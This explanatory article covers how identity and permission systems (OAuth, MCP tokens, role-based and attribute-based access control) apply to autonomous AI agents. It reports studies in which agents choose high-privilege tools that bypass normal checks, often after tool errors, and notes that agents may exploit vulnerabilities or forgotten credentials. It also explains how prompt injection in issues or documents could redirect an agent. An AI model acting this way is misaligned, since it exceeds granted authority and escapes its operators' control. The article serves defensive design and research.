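# Identity and permissions for autonomous AI agents, and how they differ from human user accounts

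## What do identity and permission mean when the user is a program?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it finishes a task. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, read a file or change a customer's record. Most files and records are on systems that restrict access, so a system that receives an agent's request has to determine who is making it (identity) and whether that party is allowed what it requests (permission). Both ideas developed on shared computers whose users were people at terminals, and it is not yet clear how well they apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a consultation paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes to study how a company's access systems can tell agents from human users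 and keep someone accountable for what the agents do.

Suppose a programmer named Alice works for a company that keeps its code on a hosting service. The code for each product is in a repository, a folder with its full history of changes. The service also keeps a list of issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. Whenever somebody changes the code, the service runs a build, which assembles the program and tests it. Alice asks an AI agent, a coding assistant, to summarise the open issues of one repository and then to fix the build, which keeps failing. The agent only has to read the issues to summarise them, but to fix the build it will have to change something, and nobody, including Alice, knows yet what.

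### One request, from name to log entry

Suppose first that Alice opens the issue list herself. She types her user name, which is her identifier, the unique name the hosting service uses for her. It isn't secret, so typing it doesn't prove that she is Alice. She then types her password, which is a credential, something she presents to show that the identifier is hers. Checking the user name and password against the service's records is called authentication.

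Once the service has identified her, it performs authorization, which means checking whether she may do what she asks. Each of her permissions allows one operation on one resource. The service finds one for reading this repository's issues and sends her the page. It also logs her identifier, the operation and the time, so that somebody can later find out who did what.

The scheme dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described a wall around each protected object, a door in the wall, and a guard who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. The paper calls anyone or anything that can receive access a "principal", and its glossary calls the principal the "unit of accountability" in a computer system, which is why the log entry needs a name. The guard must also check every access to every object,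 a rule the paper calls complete mediation, so a check at login alone is not enough. In practice, Alice's browser receives a temporary credential when she logs in and sends it with each later click, so she doesn't have to retype her password.

Suppose the company wants a copy of the repository every night. The program that makes the copy runs unattended and has no phone to receive a login code. Someone could store Alice's password in it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The program has to keep the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and Alice can't limit how long that access lasts. She can revoke it only by changing her password, which also locks out every other program that uses that password. The log would also record the program's nightly activity as Alice's.

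Administrators therefore give such a program a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. The service still authenticates the program and then authorizes its requests, as it would for a person. The identifier might be "nightly-copy", the credential might be a cryptographic key that an administrator has installed, and the log names the program. But no person is involved at the moment of the request. Somebody at the company chose the program's permissions weeks earlier, after a programmer had written down every step it would take.

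Alice's assistant fits neither description. It is a program, so it cannot log in the way she does. But it is working for her this morning, at her request, and it should see only issues that she is allowed to see.

### Inside the agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no connection to the hosting service and cannot open one. The program around it does that work, and for this reason Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that publishes most internet standards), class an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs its own identity. Their account of the loop, applied to Alice's first request, goes like this:

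1. Alice types the task. The assistant runs on her laptop or on a vendor's platform, and the operating system or platform has to recognise it, as it would any other application.
2. The assistant sends the model Alice's words, together with descriptions of the tools it can call. The service that runs the model has to recognise the assistant and decide whether it may use the model.
3. The model's reply names a tool and fills in the inputs: list the issues, this repository, open ones only. At this point nothing has touched the repository, because the reply is still only text.
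4. The assistant carries out the call. The server behind the tool has to recognise the assistant and check that it may read these issues. If the tool fetches its data from a further service, that service has to recognise its caller as well.
5. The issues come back. The assistant adds them to the text and returns to step 2, perhaps because the model's next reply will call for the comments on one of them.
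6. When no calls remain, the assistant gives Alice her summary.

One sentence from Alice can set off a long series of requests, and she is present only for the first. A tool in step 4 may itself be an agent with its own loop, in which case the same checks happen again inside that loop.

Other systems recognise the program, not the model. Kasselman and colleagues conclude from this division of labour that the model must have no access to the agent's credentials. The text a model reads may include an instruction planted by an outsider (a prompt injection), which could lead the model to reveal a password it had seen. The program can attach the credential in step 4 without the model reading it.

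Steps 3 and 4 are easier if assistants and tools share a format, because otherwise each assistant needs its own connector to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that lets agents find and call tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and a year later donated it to a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The hosting service runs an MCP server, which offers tools. The assistant contains an MCP client, which sends one kind of message to list the tools and another to call one.

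Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, each of these messages stands alone and carries the name of the program that sent it. The sample in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) comes from a program named "my-app", version 1.0. That name is an identifier, but it doesn't prove the program's identity because no credential backs it. A server that opened its data to anything named "my-app" would therefore give access to any program that used the name. The project's Model Context Protocol documentation, which describes an earlier version, lists debugging and compatibility as the purposes of exchanging names.

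Proof of authorization has to be sent separately, but the authorization rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) are optional. If a remote server applies them, the client must attach an access token to every request, even within a single session, much as the principle of complete mediation requires. For a tool that runs locally on the user's machine, the rules say the client should take credentials from its environment, which can include any keys the user has stored there.

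### A token instead of a password

The access token comes from OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to a service, often with a user's consent. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own credential for accessing the photographs, so she doesn't have to share her password with the printing service.

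OAuth has four parties, and *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the next version, keeps the same four. The word "client" confuses newcomers because in OAuth it always means a program, not a customer.

| Party | What it does | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| User (OAuth's "resource owner") | Grants access | Alice |
| Client | Wants access, and presents the token | The coding assistant |
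| Authorization server | Authenticates the user, obtains approval, issues the token | The hosting service's login server |
| Resource server | Holds the data and checks the token | The hosting service's MCP server |

When Alice asks for the summary, the assistant sends her browser to the authorization server with a request to read issues. She logs in there, as she does on any other morning, and approves. The browser carries a temporary code back to the assistant, which exchanges the code for an access token. During that exchange, in the arrangement that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the assistant also authenticates itself with its own credential. So two separate authentications have taken place, Alice's and the assistant's, and her password never passed through the program. (A program that works for nobody in particular, like the nightly copier, can skip the browser and obtain a token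 with its own credential alone, under an authorization that someone arranged beforehand.)

An access token is a time-limited credential that specifies what its holder may do. In the format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, one field identifies the agent and another identifies the user it acts for, so the assistant can work for Alice under its own name. A third field holds the scope, which limits what the token allows. OAuth leaves each service to define its own scopes. The hosting service might have one for reading issues and another for changing code. A token with only the first scope doesn't let the assistant change anything, provided that the resource server enforces the limit, as Hardt and colleagues require.

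Alice then asks the assistant to fix the build. The assistant tries to save a change to a file, but its token covers only issues. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, the server should refuse with HTTP error code 403, which means that the proof is valid but the permission is missing, and list the scopes that the operation requires. If the token had expired, the server would have returned 401 because it had no valid proof. These codes correspond to the two checks in the walk-through. After a 403, the assistant can return to the authorization server and request a wider token, which Alice may have to approve.

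A token also stores the result of an earlier access decision. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage because the authorization server can apply the company's rules once, when it issues the token, and the resource server then only has to confirm that the token is valid. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an authority check, because that result has to change whenever the authority does. If Alice's manager takes her off the project at lunchtime, the assistant's token from the morning may keep working until it expires. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but don't eliminate it.

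### The least set of privileges

The usual rule for deciding how much access the assistant's token should grant is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that programs and users alike should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that a principal with few permissions can do little harm through an accident or error. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The principle already covers agents because it applies to programs as well as people and does not assume malice.

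Least privilege is easy to apply to the summary task. The assistant needs to read the issues in one repository, and it doesn't need Alice's other repositories or her write access to the code. But if it runs on her laptop and can reach her stored keys, it could use them to make changes even if its own token is read-only. Least privilege therefore has to limit the assistant's effective authority, which is everything it can cause to happen through the credentials and tools it can reach.

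The broken build is a harder case. The fault may be in the code, the build settings or an outside component, and the assistant has to investigate to find out which. A token narrow enough to be safe may stop it halfway, while one wide enough for every possible repair will allow more than the actual repair needs. Least privilege requires somebody to say in advance what the job needs, and Alice has said only "fix it". Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a task in plain language into a list of permissions, but their proposal doesn't cover how that step would work. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at the time of deployment, which actions it will need to take.

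## How does an agent differ from a person, or an ordinary program, as the holder of an account?

User accounts and service accounts both rely on assumptions about the holder that are not written in the permissions. The table compares a person like Alice, an ordinary program like the nightly copier, and an agent like Alice's assistant.

| | Person | Ordinary program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the account and vouches for the holder | The employer, after hiring | An administrator who knows what the program does | A user, a script or another agent, sometimes with no further check |
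| Login | Password, phone code or fingerprint | Key or certificate, with nobody present | Key or certificate, often with a token from a user; sometimes the user's own password |
| Copies at once | One | One or many, all doing the same job | One or many, often doing different jobs |
| Lifespan | Years | Often years, though single copies may last minutes | Minutes to months |
| Predictability | Moderate | High, because it follows written steps | Low, because it picks its steps as it goes |
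| Can text talk it into something? | Yes, by deception | Only through a flaw in the code | Yes, through almost anything it reads |
| Does it fear sanctions? | Yes | No | No |
| Who answers for it | The person | The owner, if anyone recorded one | Disputed |

### Creation, copies and login

An employee has an account because the company hired her. Many companies link their account software to personnel records, so her access starts when she joins, is updated when she changes roles and ends when she leaves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, recommends managing agents the same way. But nobody hires an agent, so no personnel record triggers the process. Microsoft says Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little programming, automatically gives each new agent an identity in the company's directory.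 The employee who wanted the agent may be the only person vouching for it.

Microsoft argues that accounts designed for programs don't suit agents because such accounts assume long-term stability and a known owner. An agent may exist for only a few minutes, and an automated process may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. A short lifespan is a fairly weak argument for a new kind of account, because cloud systems already start and stop short-lived copies of ordinary programs. Kasselman and colleagues point to existing software that automatically gives these copies short-lived credentials.

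A bigger difference is that copies of one agent can do unrelated work. Every copy of the nightly copier copies repositories, but a hundred copies of Alice's assistant may be fixing builds, deleting old code and answering customers at the same moment. An investigator learns very little from a log entry that gives only their shared name. *Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads*, an essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, describes logs in which dozens of agents share one token. An entry shows that the token read a customer record, but not which agent used the token or for what task.

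Agents log in the way programs do, without a password or a fingerprint. But some systems accept only human users, so Microsoft lets a company pair each agent's identity with its own special user account. The agent can then work in a system built for people, while the directory still records that it is software.

### What holds each of them back

Alice's permissions probably allow more than her job requires. She may be able to delete the whole repository, but she doesn't because she knows it would be a disaster and fears losing her job. The nightly copier may have excess permissions too, but its fixed code contains no step that deletes anything. In both cases, permissions are only part of what prevents damage.

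An agent has no fixed sequence of steps that an administrator could read in advance. Drawing on public comments on the consultation paper by Booth and colleagues, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in the NIST post *Back to the Future* that agents can unpredictably try several paths to a goal. With broad access, an agent may use unexpected tools and delete entire datasets. Even with strictly limited access, it may exploit a vulnerability or find credentials that somebody forgot to revoke.

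An agent also lacks Alice's reasons for restraint. According to Unmitigated Risk, agents "possess neither liability nor common sense." The claim about common sense is too strong, because current models do decline some harmful requests. But a company can't rely on those refusals as it relies on the restraint of an employee who has something to lose. An administrator can cut off an agent that has misbehaved, but that threat gives the next agent no personal stake in behaving well.

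Text can also redirect an agent. A swindler can deceive Alice, but input to the copier can change what it does only if the code has a flaw. An agent's instructions and the documents it reads are both in ordinary language, so it may follow instructions planted in a document, an attack called prompt injection. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) warns that giving an agent a service account repeats an old problem with a new kind of holder, whose "judgment" depends partly on what it reads. Auth0, which like Okta sells identity software, adds that without predictable code to rely on, the credential's scope is one of the few limits left. A permission that Alice has held harmlessly for years may therefore be dangerous in an agent's account.

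### Who answers for an agent

Alice answers for what she does with her account, but it is less clear who answers for a program's. Microsoft writes that its accounts for applications are expected to have a known owner. Kalyanasundaram writes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a paper from a workshop on digital identity, that service accounts have no designated owner, expiry date or link to a responsible party. Microsoft is describing how companies should run such accounts, while Kalyanasundaram is describing what often happens.

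People disagree even about who should be responsible for what an agent does. Suppose Alice's colleague Bob builds an agent in Copilot Studio, and when Alice asks it to tidy up the repository, it deletes the wrong code.

- Microsoft's directory records Bob, who created the agent, as its sponsor. A sponsor is the person or group Microsoft treats as accountable for an agent.
- AEGIS (2026), a response to NIST's consultation, places accountability on the principal who delegated the task, which here means Alice.
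- Kalyanasundaram wants the company to assign a liable person or team when it registers the agent, and it could choose someone other than Alice or Bob.

The company doesn't have to settle this before the accident if its records are good enough. A log entry that names both the agent and Alice leads an investigator to Alice directly, and to Bob through the directory. If the entry names only Alice, the investigator may never learn that an agent was involved.

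### Two ways of borrowing a person's account

The quickest way to put an agent to work is to let it use an account that already exists.

Alice can give the assistant her user name and password, despite the problems that ruled this out for the nightly copier. Fisher and Galluzzo write that people commonly do this with both personal and work credentials. Their main objection is about accountability, since the service checks the permissions correctly but misidentifies who is using them.

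The damage is greatest where a service needs non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that someone can't later deny an action. Fisher and Galluzzo mention financial transactions and the sharing of health information. Suppose the assistant has Alice's banking password and pays the wrong person. The bank's log shows Alice as the user who made the payment. She can plausibly say that her assistant did it, but neither she nor the bank can prove from the log whether that's true.

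Banks and shops can do little about this, because they don't control their customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way to connect an agent is also easy. Some systems have no secure way yet. Unmitigated Risk points out that many older systems accept a password or a passkey but cannot record that one party is acting for another, so an agent has to log in as the user. The essay argues for better controls on delegated authority but admits it has no good answer for these systems.

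Alice can also lend out her account without giving anyone a password. When she starts the assistant on her laptop, the operating system normally runs it under her local account, as it does her other programs. The assistant can then read her files, run commands and use any keys she has stored. Fisher and Galluzzo object that this lets an agent impersonate the user and gives it broad access. When the agent runs a command that Alice neither understood nor agreed to, the record still shows her authorization, so it is no longer good evidence of what she did. Her employer also finds it harder to keep a central register of its agents, and people who run agents locally tend to leave long-lasting credentials in files.

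Word processors have run under their users' accounts for decades with little trouble for accountability. South's description of how people instruct software suggests a reason. A click on a "delete" button is a clear, traceable sign that the user wanted the deletion, so recording it under her name is accurate enough. An agent has to infer what its user wants from a typed sentence, a forwarded email or a scanned invoice, and then work out the steps. If Alice asks an agent for a working build and it deletes a folder along the way, "Alice deleted the folder" is a poor description of what happened.

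Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to go on running agents locally, and they suggest using a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and commands the agent can reach. This reduces the damage an agent can do on the laptop, but it doesn't correct records kept elsewhere. If the assistant logs in to the hosting service from inside the sandbox with Alice's password, the service still records its actions as Alice's. To correct that, the agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates it, as Fisher and Galluzzo recommend for agents generally.

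### Workload, user or third class?

Most people who write about the problem agree that an agent should have its own identity, but they disagree about what kind of thing an agent is, and therefore about how far existing systems for managing identity and permissions are adequate.

Kasselman and colleagues class an agent as a workload. They argue that decades of work on identity already cover most of what agents need, while teams that don't know this work keep designing replacements that won't work together. In their presentation to the IETF, they criticise "a tendency to invent new 'AI' protocols" and propose to fill gaps in the existing standards one at a time. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the proposal, and by September 2026 a successor document had replaced it, according to the IETF's record of the proposal. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, takes the same approach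 in its own product. Its *Manage workload identities with AgentCore Identity* describes agent identities as workload identities with specialised attributes.

Yaron Sheffer, who supports the proposal, raised one of the best objections to it in a June 2026 review, which Bu (2026) quotes in a reply on the group's mailing list. Sheffer wrote that the workload model fits software that a company builds and manages itself much better than it fits agents bought or rented from a vendor. The company may be unable to verify what a rented agent is running, install credentials in it or control how long its identity lasts.

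Unmitigated Risk objects to the workload view because, to make a workload identity suit an agent, engineers have to borrow everything important from systems for human users, namely delegation, consent and authority that ends with the session. This is a good argument against treating an agent as only a workload. It is weaker against Kasselman and colleagues, who already use OAuth for delegation and consent.

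South's paper stresses the differences between agents and other software, and finds that today's standards cover only the simpler cases. They work well when the user waits for the result and all the systems involved are in one trust domain, meaning they rely on the same authority to verify identities. Alice's issue summary meets both conditions, but would not if the assistant needed data from a supplier that doesn't recognise her company's login server, or needed a new approval hours after she had gone home. A different problem arises if the assistant joins a team chat and takes requests from both Alice and a contractor who is allowed to see less than she is. South found no popular protocol for an agent shared this way.

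The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, as revised in July 2026, partly answers South. It describes how an agent can exchange a token from one authority for a token from another, and how a server can send an approval request to the user's phone, though it acknowledges that the phone method works poorly when the agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task. It helps less with the team chat, because its tokens have only one field for the user. The two documents still agree more than their framing suggests, since South also recommends building on existing standards. South expects that companies will most likely begin with an enhanced service account, which adds details such as the agent's model and version.

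Others would treat agents much like staff. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2025 that companies would "onboard them just like you onboard an employee" (quoted in Dern, 2025, *AI Agents*). In its Agent 365 documentation, Microsoft describes an identity with capabilities "similar to a human employee" and says an agent's user account can have a human manager. Dern, writing for an identity security vendor, replies that agents don't log in with passwords, have no designated owner and often have no formal process for removing their access. An onboarding procedure might well correct the last two problems, which are failings of companies. A better objection is that personnel procedures also depend on an employee's judgement and fear of dismissal.

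AEGIS proposes a third class of principal for agents because they keep the same identity while their intent changes. It would base each access decision on the agent's identity, the action and the agent's current intent. The assistant could then delete old code while its task was to tidy the repository, but not while its task was to summarise issues.

Unmitigated Risk compares a robot arm with a consultant to explain why purpose might matter so much. The arm moves bolts from one bin to one hole, and the system shuts it down if it reaches anywhere else. A company that hires a consultant to improve efficiency can't list every room the consultant will need to enter, so it provides a badge, a brief and some limits. Agents resemble the consultant because they find out what they need as they work. The essay places them closer to human users than to workloads, and concludes that they will eventually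 need something new that draws on both.

The essay also includes two difficulties for its own view. First, many of today's agents do short, well-defined jobs, for which workload identity is a reasonable fit. Second, only another language model could judge whether a request serves a goal like "fix the billing error", so the check could fail in the same ways as the agent it is meant to control.

*AI Agent Identity*, by ZITADEL, another seller of identity software, argues that the third class is not new. It says a request could always come from a person, from a program with a fixed job, or from software acting for a person under a limited grant that the person can revoke. OAuth has modelled the last case since 2007, but companies treated it as a technical detail. ZITADEL thinks an agent can use a service account if no other program shares it. But it also says every grant of authority to an agent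 must be traceable to a specific task and to whoever authorized it, and concedes that standard service-account practice doesn't provide this.

Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* presents Google's agent identity as a "first-class principal type" distinct from human identities and generic service accounts. But the identity is built on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying workloads, and Google Cloud also lists agent identities among its managed workload identities, so the label alone does little to establish how agents differ from other programs. Google Cloud explains that, unlike service accounts, agent identities are by default not shared between workloads, nobody can impersonate them, and developers can't create long-lived keys for them.

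Kalyanasundaram proposes four requirements that apply whatever the label. Each agent needs an identity that can be traced to a liable owner, and permissions that can be narrower than those of the user who launched it. Administrators must be able to suspend it without disrupting its users, and the systems it accesses must be able to identify both who delegated the task and who is carrying it out. Alice's borrowed account meets none of these requirements. A service account reserved for the assistant can meet the first three if the company records an owner, but the hosting service can't determine from that account alone that the assistant is working for Alice.

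## Why do roles designed for employees fit agents poorly?

Even with its own account, Alice's assistant can do nothing until somebody gives that account permissions. Companies rarely choose permissions for each employee individually. Many use role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators attach permissions to job roles and then assign people to the roles. If Alice changes jobs within the company, an administrator moves her from one role to another. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu et al., 2001) points out that without roles, somebody would have to revoke her old permissions individually and then grant the new ones. According to NIST, RBAC became an American standard in 2004. The obvious plan is to give the assistant a role as well.

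### What RBAC takes for granted

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, define the basic version. It starts from a set of users U, a set of roles R, a set of permissions P and a set of sessions S, where a session is roughly one login. Two relations and two functions connect them:

- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, pairs permissions with the roles that carry them.
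- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, pairs users with the roles they belong to.
- The function user(s) gives the one user to whom session s belongs.
- The function roles(s) gives the roles that are active in session s. They must all be roles that UA gives to that user.

A session has every permission that at least one of its active roles carries, or {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s)}. Suppose Alice is both a developer and a release manager. On most days she activates only the developer role, so she can't publish a release by mistake.

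These definitions don't require a user to be a person. Sandhu and colleagues define a user as a human being for simplicity, but add that the concept could cover "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". An administrator can therefore add the assistant to U, and the access software will handle it correctly. But much of RBAC's usefulness depends on facts about employees that the definitions don't mention.

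One of these facts is that jobs change slowly. Working out which permissions a developer needs takes technical skill, but a company can do it once and reuse the answer for every developer it hires. A NIST study of 28 organisations, cited by Sandhu and colleagues, indicated that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership. The assistant's role keeps the same member, but the job changes with each sentence Alice types.

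Basic RBAC also lets users choose which of their roles are active in a session, and relies on them to choose sensibly. Alice can choose well because she knows what she is about to do. If the assistant's language model made the choice, an instruction planted in an issue could cause it to activate the release manager role.

Companies also use roles to divide sensitive jobs between people. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a rule that nobody may both request spending and approve it. The rule makes fraud harder because two employees would have to conspire. It may offer less protection when two agents running on the same language model fill those roles, because one misleading invoice might fool both.

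Lastly, RBAC checks each operation separately. Sandhu and colleagues placed sequences of operations outside its scope. A purchase requisition, for example, has to go through several steps before it becomes an order. Employees can learn these steps from colleagues and written procedures, but an agent that works out its own steps may skip one that no permission check enforces.

### Sixteen idle permissions

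Suppose the company creates one role for the assistant that covers five tasks, and each task needs four permissions that the other tasks don't.

| Task | Permissions it needs |
|---|---|
| Summarise issues | List issues, read issues, read comments, read labels |
| Fix a build | Read code, write code, read build logs, start a build |
| Answer customers | Read tickets, read customer records, send replies, close tickets |
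| Update the website | Read drafts, edit pages, upload images, publish pages |
| Release a new version | Create a version number, sign the package, upload it, announce it |

The role has 20 permissions, but the assistant needs only four of them for any one task, so the other 16 are unused. Real tasks overlap more than this. If all five tasks shared two permissions, the role would need only 12, and eight would be unused during each task. But the unused share also grows with the number of tasks. If a role covered 20 tasks of this size with no permissions in common, 95% of its permissions would be unused during each task.

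Alice's own role may well have just as many unused permissions, but the assistant lacks her reasons for not using them. If a bug report contained an instruction to look up customer records and the assistant followed it, the access check would allow the lookup.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a realistic setup much like Alice's. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server, with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository.

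The company could split the assistant's role into five smaller ones and activate one at a time, which would leave no permission unused in the invented example. But the table omits repositories, and permission to write code always applies to a particular repository. Parkinson and colleagues count authority in units, each of which is one class of operation on one resource. Ten repositories and three classes of operation (read, write and administer) make 30 units. If a task may need any subset of them, there are 2³⁰ possible roles, or about 1.07 billion.

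In practice, that figure is too high. Permission to write usually includes permission to read, and permission to administer usually includes both. Each repository then has four levels of access, counting no access, so ten repositories have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Many tasks involve only one or two repositories. There are 30 ways to give access to one repository and 405 ways to give access to two, which makes 435 roles. A script could create them all, but no manager could review them the way they would review a short list of jobs. An eleventh repository would add 93 more roles.

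Someone would also have to pick the right role before the work begins, and even a precise description of the task may not determine which role that is. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that different plans for the same goal need different permissions. In its example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and only the second plan needs permission to disclose them.

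These difficulties don't affect every agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places agents on a scale from workflows a developer has fixed to workflows the language model decides as it runs. An agent that only sorts and forwards support tickets is near the fixed end. A role would suit it well because it has something close to a job.

### Permissions that nobody removes

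Excess permissions matter more when companies leave them in place, and Parkinson and colleagues cite two measurements suggesting that companies don't regularly remove them. Both measurements concern people and ordinary programs, not AI agents.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities, meaning people and programs together, used only 1% of the permissions they had. Programs and other workloads used less than 5% of theirs. More than 60% of all identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments across Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

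The 1% figure probably reflects the habit of granting every permission at once more than any fault in carefully designed roles. The clouds have more than 40,000 permissions between them, and more than half of the identities were "super admins" with access to everything. An identity with 40,000 permissions would have to use 400 different ones to reach even 1%. Microsoft sells software for removing unused permissions, and it doesn't explain in the report how it selected the assessments or calculated the average.

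Microsoft advises companies to track the "predictable behavior patterns" of workloads and cut their permissions to match. That would work for a nightly copying job, but less well for an assistant that fixes broken builds, because last month's log doesn't show which permissions the assistant will need next month. A permission may go unused for most of a year and then become essential.

In the other measurement, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 GitHub workflows from 213,854 repositories for *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. A workflow is a file of steps that GitHub runs automatically, such as building and testing the code after each change. At the time, every workflow could change its repository's code unless a developer had added a setting to restrict it. Only about 900 of the workflows, or 0.2%, had the setting, and the researchers counted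 the rest as over-privileged.

The researchers inferred this from the default and didn't measure which permissions the workflows used. Some workflows have good reason to change a repository, and the sample may contain unusually many of these because the researchers found repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's automation account. The true share with excess permission is therefore probably lower than 99.8%. Still, hardly anyone in the study changed the default, even though somebody had written down each workflow's steps and could have checked them. People seem unlikely to be more careful with agents, whose needs are harder to work out.

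### Do idle permissions stay idle?

An agent might use its excess permissions without any attacker telling it to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested how often this happens.

They built 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools have modest privileges and three have high ones. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. A modest tool makes the change through the personnel system, with the normal notifications and logs. A high-privilege tool writes directly to the database and bypasses the usual checks. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the modest tools were sufficient in every scenario.

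The agent has five turns. The first time it calls a lower-privilege tool, the call fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Failures made this much more likely. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but used one in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

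*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios in October 2026 on eight models, seven of which Yang and colleagues had tested.

| Model | Over-privileged runs, first study | Over-privileged runs, re-run | Runs with any high-privilege call, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
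| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The re-run weakens the headline result. Of the six models that had exceeded 30%, it included four, and two of those fell well below 30%. The studies differed in the order in which the agent saw the tools and in how the models were hosted, so some variation is expected, but Llama's fall from 55.9% to 12.9% is too large to ignore.

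The original measure stops counting high-privilege calls once an agent has tried every lower-privilege tool, even though a second attempt with any of those tools would have succeeded. Including those calls raises Kimi K2.5's rate of high-privilege tool use from 18% to 87%. Most of this use seems to be a reaction to errors. When the lower-privilege tools worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1% of scenarios.

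Parkinson and colleagues also tried two simple remedies together: an instruction to prefer least privilege, and a label on each tool showing how much privilege it has. With both in place, Qwen3.5-397B made at least one high-privilege call in 39.3% of runs, down from 77.2%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for the remedies to be reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious even without them, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

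General safety training is no substitute either. Yang and colleagues found that one training method made Qwen2.5-7B refuse far more harmful requests but raised its over-privileged rate from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Neither study tested agents on real systems, but both put the agent in the same position as one with a broad role, because it was free to use all six tools. A role limits the agent's options but doesn't affect which one it chooses.

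### Attributes, relationships and graphs

Other kinds of access control don't depend on job titles, and they avoid the need for hundreds of roles.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by applying rules to properties of the requester, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. For example, one rule could let an agent read any repository named in its current task, provided the person it works for is still on the project. That rule replaces ten roles for reading ten repositories, and it still works when the company adds an eleventh. Rules can also depend on the time of day or the sensitivity of a file.

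Such a rule is only as reliable as its attributes, and for agents the most useful attribute is the current task. If Alice picks a repository from a menu, the attribute is reliable, but she has to know which repository the task will need. If the language model fills it in after reading her request and a few issues, a planted instruction can change it. Zhou and Zhang argue that information an agent finds may serve as evidence for a decision without granting permission. For example, a trusted directory can confirm a report's intended recipient, but it can't approve sending that person anything more.

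Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) derives permissions from links between people and things. The system stores facts such as "Alice belongs to the web team", "the web team maintains this repository" and "this issue belongs to this repository". It lets Alice read the issue because these facts connect her to it. If an administrator adds the fact that the assistant works for Alice, the assistant's access can follow hers, and removing her from the team ends access for both. However, Alice can usually see much more than the assistant's task requires. To narrow the assistant's access, somebody has to add links from each task to the resources it concerns.

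Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard that grew out of research at NIST, represents the whole policy as a graph. Users and objects belong to containers, which can belong to larger containers. An edge from a container of users to a container of objects lists the operations those users may perform on those objects. If two policies cover the same file, say one on projects and one on confidentiality, both must allow the operation. A role can be a container, so a company can keep its existing roles.

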